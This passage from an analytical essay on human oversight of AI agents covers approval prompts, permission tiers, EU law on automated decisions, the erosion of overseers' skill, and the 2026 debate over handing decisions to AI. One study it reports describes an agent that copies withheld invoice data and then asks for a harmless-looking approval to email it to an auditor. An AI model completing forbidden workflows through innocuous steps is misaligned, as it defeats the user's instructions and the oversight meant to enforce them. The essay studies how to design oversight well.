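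With this design, the person decides after the work is done, which is possible only while the changes can still be undone. It wouldn't help once B has read an offer or an agent has leaked a password. YoloFS therefore still prompts the user before an agent reads sensitive files.

### When a harmless step completes a forbidden task

An approval prompt usually describes only the next action, which may look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the company's outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Several steps later, it asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

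The agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. But approving the request would send the auditor the data that the user wanted to hold back. To notice this, the user has to connect the request with the original instruction and the earlier copying. The same could happen if the hiring committee tells an agent to keep its interview notes private and the agent uses them to write a feedback letter for A.

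The researchers tested four kinds of approval prompt with 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
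| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of their combined consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the reviewer reads that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The statement links to the steps that support this, and the reviewer judges whether sending the attachment would break the instruction.

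Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further drop in unsafe approvals, from 32.5% to 24.2%, is uncertain. After adjustment it was 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests whether they were given the log or the statement.

All the statements in this experiment were correct. In a separate test, the software that would produce them recognised 89% of 120 violations, so in practice some statements would fail to mention a violation. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong statement could itself cause over-reliance, but they haven't yet tested this.

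Violations are probably also much rarer in ordinary work than in the experiment. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests break the user's instructions, and people behave as they did in the study. Replacing the short description with the consequence statement would stop about 3 more violations, but people would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and spend nearly five more hours deciding. That could be worthwhile for requests involving confidential invoices, but clearly not for renaming files.

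### Sorting actions by stakes and reversibility

Prompts are therefore best kept for actions that could do serious harm. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement. The software blocks forbidden actions, lets low-risk actions through and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. For the hiring committee's agent, the result might look like this:

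| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low stakes | Rename a file: go ahead | Email B directions to the office: go ahead and report it |
| High stakes | Take down the advertisement: go ahead after a short delay in which the chair can cancel | Send B the offer: ask the chair |

The delay is an idea from Yan, who suggests it for reversible actions as an alternative to a prompt.

Unnecessary prompts are harmful because they can make the important ones less effective. By the earlier formula, a check is worth up to *pdL*. Suppose the agent gets 2% of its actions wrong (*p*) and the chair catches 17% of the errors (*d*). If a wrong offer wastes 50 hours of the committee's time (*L*), a prompt about the offer is worth about 10 minutes of her time. If a misnamed file wastes 5 minutes, a prompt about the file is worth one second. If dozens of prompts about files lower her catch rate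 to 5%, the prompt about the offer is worth only 3 minutes.

Some products use a simpler division between reading and changing. People seem comfortable with it, since 98% of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed were more willing to grant read-only permissions than other kinds. But the division doesn't reliably show whether an action can be undone. A user can restore an edited file from a backup, but can't make a password or medical record secret again after an agent discloses it. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should state whether the user can undo the action, and how.

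*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* notes that sorting actions into coarse categories blocks some safe ones, while very fine categories are burdensome to maintain. Whoever sorts the actions also decides which choices reach the person. If a developer classes all short emails as low-risk, the committee may never decide whether its agent should reject A and C.

### How current products divide the choices

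OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings for connected apps such as email. ChatGPT can ask before everything, ask only before making changes, approve low-risk actions automatically, or approve every supported action. The third setting applies unless another policy overrides it. Actions that may need extra review include sending an email, deleting a file, making a purchase and sharing health information, so the email to B would probably require confirmation.

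Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* describes a stricter default for its agent, Work, which asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. This is easier to understand but prompts the user more often. OpenAI's workspace agents also ask by default before making changes, but the *Workspace agents security overview* explains that an agent's author can change this default. A colleague who uses the agent could then wrongly assume it will ask first.

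Approval matters more when personal agents start tasks on their own. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, gives the example of an agent that notices a price cut on a television the user recently bought. The agent checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Because the user never asked for a refund, there is no request to compare the action with, and the approval is the user's first decision about it.

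A refusal can be harder to express than an approval. The options OpenAI lists for an approval prompt range from refusing one action to allowing all supported actions in future, but none lets the user rule out a whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between refusing a single action and refusing the approach behind it. The chair could then forbid any contact with B's employer, instead of refusing a phone call and later having to refuse an email.

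### Handing control back

Sometimes the person needs to do part of the work, not just approve it. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells users to enter passwords through a secure sign-in screen and never in the conversation. It also tells them to stop the task if ChatGPT opens the wrong site.

Handing control to the user can fail for simple technical reasons. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the screen was frozen when the user was asked to take over manually. The review also explains that consequential actions on a website need separate confirmation, even if the user has already given permission to use the site.

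Someone also has to be available to make the choice. Anthropic explains that when Claude Code runs without a user interface and the reviewing model keeps blocking its actions, the software ends the task. This is inconvenient if the block was a mistake, but it prevents the agent from going ahead just because nobody objected.

The person who takes over needs the skill to do the work and a clear record of what the agent has already done. If the agent has discussed salary with B, the chair has to know what it told B before writing the offer.

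## Should people keep the final choice?

The designs in the last two sections try to keep the final choice with people. The usual argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Some decisions belong to people who can answer for them.
2. A person with the last say makes the decision.
3. That person will catch enough errors, or protect enough else of value, to justify the cost.

If all three claims are true, people should have the last say on the decisions the first claim covers. But any one of them can be false while the other two are true.

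### Why someone should have to answer

If the hiring committee rejects C, she can ask why. A member can give a reason, admit that it was a bad one and reopen her file. A model can also produce a reason on request, but it may have little to do with what produced the ranking. The company can also discipline a committee member who lied, which isn't possible with a model.

Much of the theory behind this premise comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. They argue that people need two powers over any AI system. One is to define its goals, and the other is to have final authority over crucial choices, especially those that affect safety or justice. They would grade the second power by risk:

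| Risk | Examples | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Data entry, basic customer support | The AI |
| Moderate | Shopping suggestions, content moderation | The AI proposes and a person supervises |
| High | Surgical robots, autonomous weapons | A person, with the AI only in support |

One objection is that an organisation can be held responsible for a decision that none of its people made. Air Canada was held responsible for misleading information that a customer got from its chatbot rather than from an employee. A company could compensate anyone wronged by a decision it had let an AI make.

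Compensation may be enough when a program gets a refund wrong, but a defendant who spends months in jail because a program rated her a flight risk has a stronger complaint. She can reasonably want a person with the power to release her to consider her case. Even if an organisation pays compensation, it still needs someone on its staff who can explain or correct the decision.

The premise therefore seems right for decisions like bail, but not for every high-stakes decision. A passenger hurt in a crash wishes the car had braked in time, whether a person or an AI controlled the brakes. Similarly, whether a surgeon should overrule a surgical robot depends largely on which of them operates better. Liu and Xu's grading doesn't account for this difference. It reserves for people the decisions in which mistakes do the most harm, even though a more accurate AI would also prevent the most harm there.

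### Whether the last say is the decision

A judge who signs an order her clerk drafted has made the order, because she could have refused to sign it. By the same reasoning, a chair who approves the AI's choice of B has decided to hire B, regardless of who suggested B first.

This works only if the chair could really have refused. Otherwise her authority is formal but not effective. European law has had to draw this line, because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and demand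 that a human intervene.

Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a company can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "confirm". Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must oversee it, and that oversight must be more than a token gesture.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a loan applicant, and the bank had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank decided. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the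 applicant would have rights against the bank, which didn't know how the score was calculated, but not against the agency, which did.

Having a person make the final choice therefore does not guarantee that the decision is theirs. Suppose an outside firm scores A, B and C, and the committee has rejected nearly everyone who scored below 60. The ruling concerned credit, but under its reasoning a score of 55 would itself probably count as a decision to reject.

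The test has a weakness, because a bank that checked every file carefully and found the scores sound would also follow them almost every time. To tell whether the staff made the decision or just accepted the score, a court would also have to know what they did before they agreed. The remedy has the same problem, because when a rejected applicant demands human intervention, the employee who reviews the case may also just confirm the score.

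Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the Act as requiring that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard, override or reverse it. A committee can have these abilities without using them, so the same ranking software could comply with Article 14 and still count as the decision-maker under Article 22 of the GDPR.

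The two articles also apply from different dates. Article 22 has applied since 2018. The Act's duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants and scoring credit, were due to apply in August 2026. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Jordan Mills, 2026), an amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and left the human oversight duties unchanged. For other high-risk systems, the duties apply from August 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendments are more cosmetic than real and only gave the EU more time. The GDPR may change too. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

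In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and found that they rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people can't do. In his view, requiring oversight does harm because it makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility.

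The blame may then fall on the employee who approved the output. Elish (2019) calls this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* describes operators who had little control over an automated system but took the blame when it failed, which protected the system's reputation. Zheng and colleagues give a similar warning about researchers who approve an AI's work without a real chance to inspect it.

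If a person only signs off on what the AI has decided, they answer for a decision they didn't make. That may be worse than having nobody sign, because C would think that someone had considered her application, and the company would have less reason to look for the fault in its software.

Defenders of the final say can reply that employers should make sure the person really decides. The chair does if she has the evidence and the time to read it, knows enough to judge it, and can refuse as easily as she can approve. Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to present evidence for the kind of oversight they plan and submit it to public review. But a final say that meets these conditions takes far more time and effort than a click, so it has to achieve more to be worth having.

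### When overriding the AI pays

An *override* is a case in which the person ends with a different answer from the AI's. In a yes-or-no task, every override either corrects an error or spoils a right answer, so the last say raises accuracy above the AI's own only if correct overrides outnumber wrong ones. In the earlier example of a hundred decisions, there were 4 correct overrides and 7 wrong ones, so accuracy fell from the AI's 80% to 77%. (With more than two options, a person can also replace one wrong answer with another, which changes nothing.)

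The condition becomes harder to meet as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil. Suppose a careful person wrongly overrides only 1% of the AI's right answers:

| AI's accuracy | AI errors in 1,000 decisions | Right answers the person spoils | Share of errors the person must catch to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| 90% | 100 | 9 | 9% |
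| 95% | 50 | 9.5 | 19% |
| 99% | 10 | 9.9 | 99% |
| 99.5% | 5 | 9.95 | Impossible |

At 99.5%, this person would lower accuracy even if they caught every error. They could help only by overriding much more rarely.

Recent evidence on experts is mostly unfavourable to leaving them the final choice. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians overrode the AI correctly 31 times and wrongly 67 times. In the Kenyan clinics, expert reviewers thought relatively few of the officers' decisions on whether to follow a red alert were justified.

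Overrides can also help a great deal. In the bird-photograph experiment, people were better than the AI at the start, and with its help they did far better than the AI alone. One of the best reasons to override an AI is knowing something it doesn't. A member of the hiring committee may have worked with B, and a branch manager may know that a bankruptcy followed a flood. Written test cases may hide this advantage because they can give the person and the AI the same information, as the dermatologists' multiple-choice questions did. The Kenyan officers saw real patients and might have noticed things that the expert reviewers couldn't, so the 28% could be too harsh on them.

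Counting overrides also treats all errors as equally bad. In the example, the 4 correct overrides would outweigh the 7 wrong ones if each prevented more than 1.75 times as much harm as a wrong one caused. A doctor who stops four dangerous discharges and orders seven unnecessary scans has probably done more good than harm. Giving a person the final choice is therefore most useful when one kind of error is much worse than the other and the person leans towards avoiding the worse one.

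Keeping the final choice may also protect things other than accuracy. If the committee chooses, C gets a hearing and the members understand whom they are hiring. According to 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly wrote that people may want to take part in some activities even if AI does them better, so that they keep their understanding and control of important matters. A committee could reasonably accept a few worse hires for these benefits, but it would be much harder for a hospital to accept a few more deaths.

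### How overseeing AI wears down the overseer

A common hope is that people who keep the last say will also keep the skill to use it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the opposite happens. They start from the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails and help is needed most. For AI agents, the argument runs as follows:

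1. People who delegate work get less practice at looking for evidence, considering alternatives and doubting what they read.
2. They start to use shortcuts. Programmers, for example, may take an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.
3. They rarely have to step in, so they lose track of what the system is doing and step in badly when they must.
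4. Developers often train models on people's approval. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training can reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next model harder to oversee.

The last step is the most worrying, because it would make the problem grow with each new model. It is also the most speculative, and the paper presents it as a potential loop. Much of the evidence for the other steps is indirect. Some of it comes from programmers' own accounts, and one cited study measured brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, a very different task from overseeing an agent.

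More direct evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors did without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres started using AI to find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. A loss of this skill would matter because doctors need to be able to find growths unaided to notice what the AI has missed.

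One of the three opposing views that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and will fade as people adapt, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as a plan unfolds, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. Their reply shows that overseeing an agent is harder than using a search engine, but not that people can't learn to do it, and nobody has studied people who oversee agents for long enough to know whether they can.

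Another view is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that people need attention and judgement to use an explanation, and these wear down. Better records also don't help someone who has been approving requests all day. The experiments on approval prompts support both sides, since clearer prompts reduced unsafe approvals but many remained.

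The third view is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers have aligned AI systems with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that no one has demonstrated such alignment, and that training on people's preferences can't achieve it if people prefer agreeable, confident answers. This is a good argument against dropping oversight of agents in general, but a weaker one against dropping it for a narrow task with a long record of results. An employer can let software sort support tickets if its error rate is known and its mistakes are easy to correct, even if the model isn't perfectly aligned.

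Some of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose would also show whether the override condition holds. An employer can plant known errors in the AI's output and count how many the overseer catches. If it also has someone review a sample of the overrides, it can estimate how many errors the overseer corrects and how many right answers the overseer replaces with wrong ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop working once people aim for it. They also recommend regular practice without AI, rotating people between tasks, and not assigning oversight to anyone who benefits from approving the output.

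If nobody funds such measures, the case for letting people make the final choice is likely to weaken as the AI makes fewer errors and the overseer catches a smaller share of them.

### The case for handing decisions over

Letting a person make the final choice harms someone if it makes outcomes worse. In November 2026, a version of this argument led to a public dispute among the leaders of AI companies.

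Madison Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to her report, Amodei and others think that once AI has proved better than people at work such as curing diseases or averting disasters, keeping control from it would be irrational and perhaps wrong. Proponents compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less, or not at all, if the cars are statistically safer than human drivers.

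In a February interview that Mills also cited, Amodei said that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

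Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task from beginning to end. He opposes the first because he thinks no gain in efficiency or security is worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination". Madison Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), reports that his view is mixed on tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, but that he thinks more autonomy is clearly desirable in many cases and will save lives. He would still slow or stop some automation, for instance to limit job losses, and wants people to supervise AI that helps build the next generation of AI.

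Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks, and Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover. Whatever Amodei privately believes, the public positions are similar. Castro observes that Altman's comments resemble Amodei's, and all three companies sell products that act for their users. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Being Against Handoverism* that AI already has some decision-making power, since a programming agent makes decisions whenever it works.

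The comparison with cars is a strong argument when applied to driving itself, because people agree that crashes are bad and anyone can count them. If passengers who grab the wheel cause more crashes than they prevent, they fail the override condition, and letting them take control has few other benefits that could justify the deaths.

The argument doesn't extend to decisions whose goal people dispute. Mills notes that Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* mentioned one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Nothing like crash statistics could show that one such distribution was better than another, because people disagree about what it should achieve.

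Many decisions also fall between the two sides of Amodei's distinction. Approving one loan is a task. But if a handful of models approve or refuse nearly every loan in a country, they largely determine who can buy a home or start a business, which looks much more like governing. Similarly, ranking applicants for one firm is a task, but if most firms use the same program, it can keep a person from being hired at any of them.

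People could also hand over decisions one at a time, each for a sensible reason, and end up with a result that nobody would have chosen. Fondacaro (2026), in *Would I Press the AI Button?*, describes Ezra Klein's worry, in a *New York Times* column, that people will hand over their lives "decision by rational decision" to systems they no longer understand. Fondacaro replies that most people already live in a world that others understand better than they do, and that the institutions around AI matter more than how clever the AI is. He is right that people depend on experts all the time, but a patient can find another doctor and voters can remove a government. A society that had handed over enough decisions to AI might have no alternative left.

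Some critics would object to AI making the final choice even if it decided well. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) argues that even optimistic visions of the future leave little room for human self-determination. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a lecture at Harvard that the AI industry has largely accepted a future in which machines take increasing control "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). If self-determination is valuable in itself, comparing the numbers of correct and wrong overrides cannot settle how much of it to give up.

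### Cases, rules, goals and taking the task back

Part of the disagreement comes from using "control" for several different choices. An employer with two hundred applications could keep or give up each of these:

| What people choose | In the hiring example |
| --- | --- |
| Each case | Whether this applicant goes on the shortlist |
| The rules | Which qualifications are essential, and which applications the AI must pass to a person |
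| The goals | What the post is for, and how much leadership counts against technical skill |
| Whether to take the task back | When to stop using the program and reopen its rejections |

People can stop deciding individual cases and keep the other three. Passengers in a self-driving car don't approve each turn, but public authorities can decide where such cars may drive and can take them off the road. This arrangement suits decisions where the answer can be checked, the AI is measurably better than people, and someone can correct the mistakes.

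Leaving the final choice to the AI doesn't suit the decision between candidates A, B and C. The committee can't check the AI's record on such choices, the answer depends on what the members value, and each candidate deserves a decision from someone who can explain it. An employer in the EU would also need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR before it could let software alone reject any of the two hundred applications.

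Keeping control of the rules can be difficult. Zheng and colleagues point out that changing a rule about who may authorise what is itself an action that someone must have the authority to take. If the program can adjust its own threshold for passing applications to a person, it controls which applications people see. The committee can also lose control of the goals if it accepts the program's suggested weights for leadership and technical skill without discussing them.

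The power to take the task back is probably the easiest to lose without noticing. The employer can cancel the software at any time, but by then it may have no recruiters who can judge 200 applications and no record of how good the program's choices were. To guard against both, it could have recruiters assess 20 randomly chosen applications in each round without seeing the program's decisions, and ask a third person to settle any disagreements. After ten rounds, the employer would still have practiced recruiters, along with 200 comparisons to help it decide whether to take the task back.
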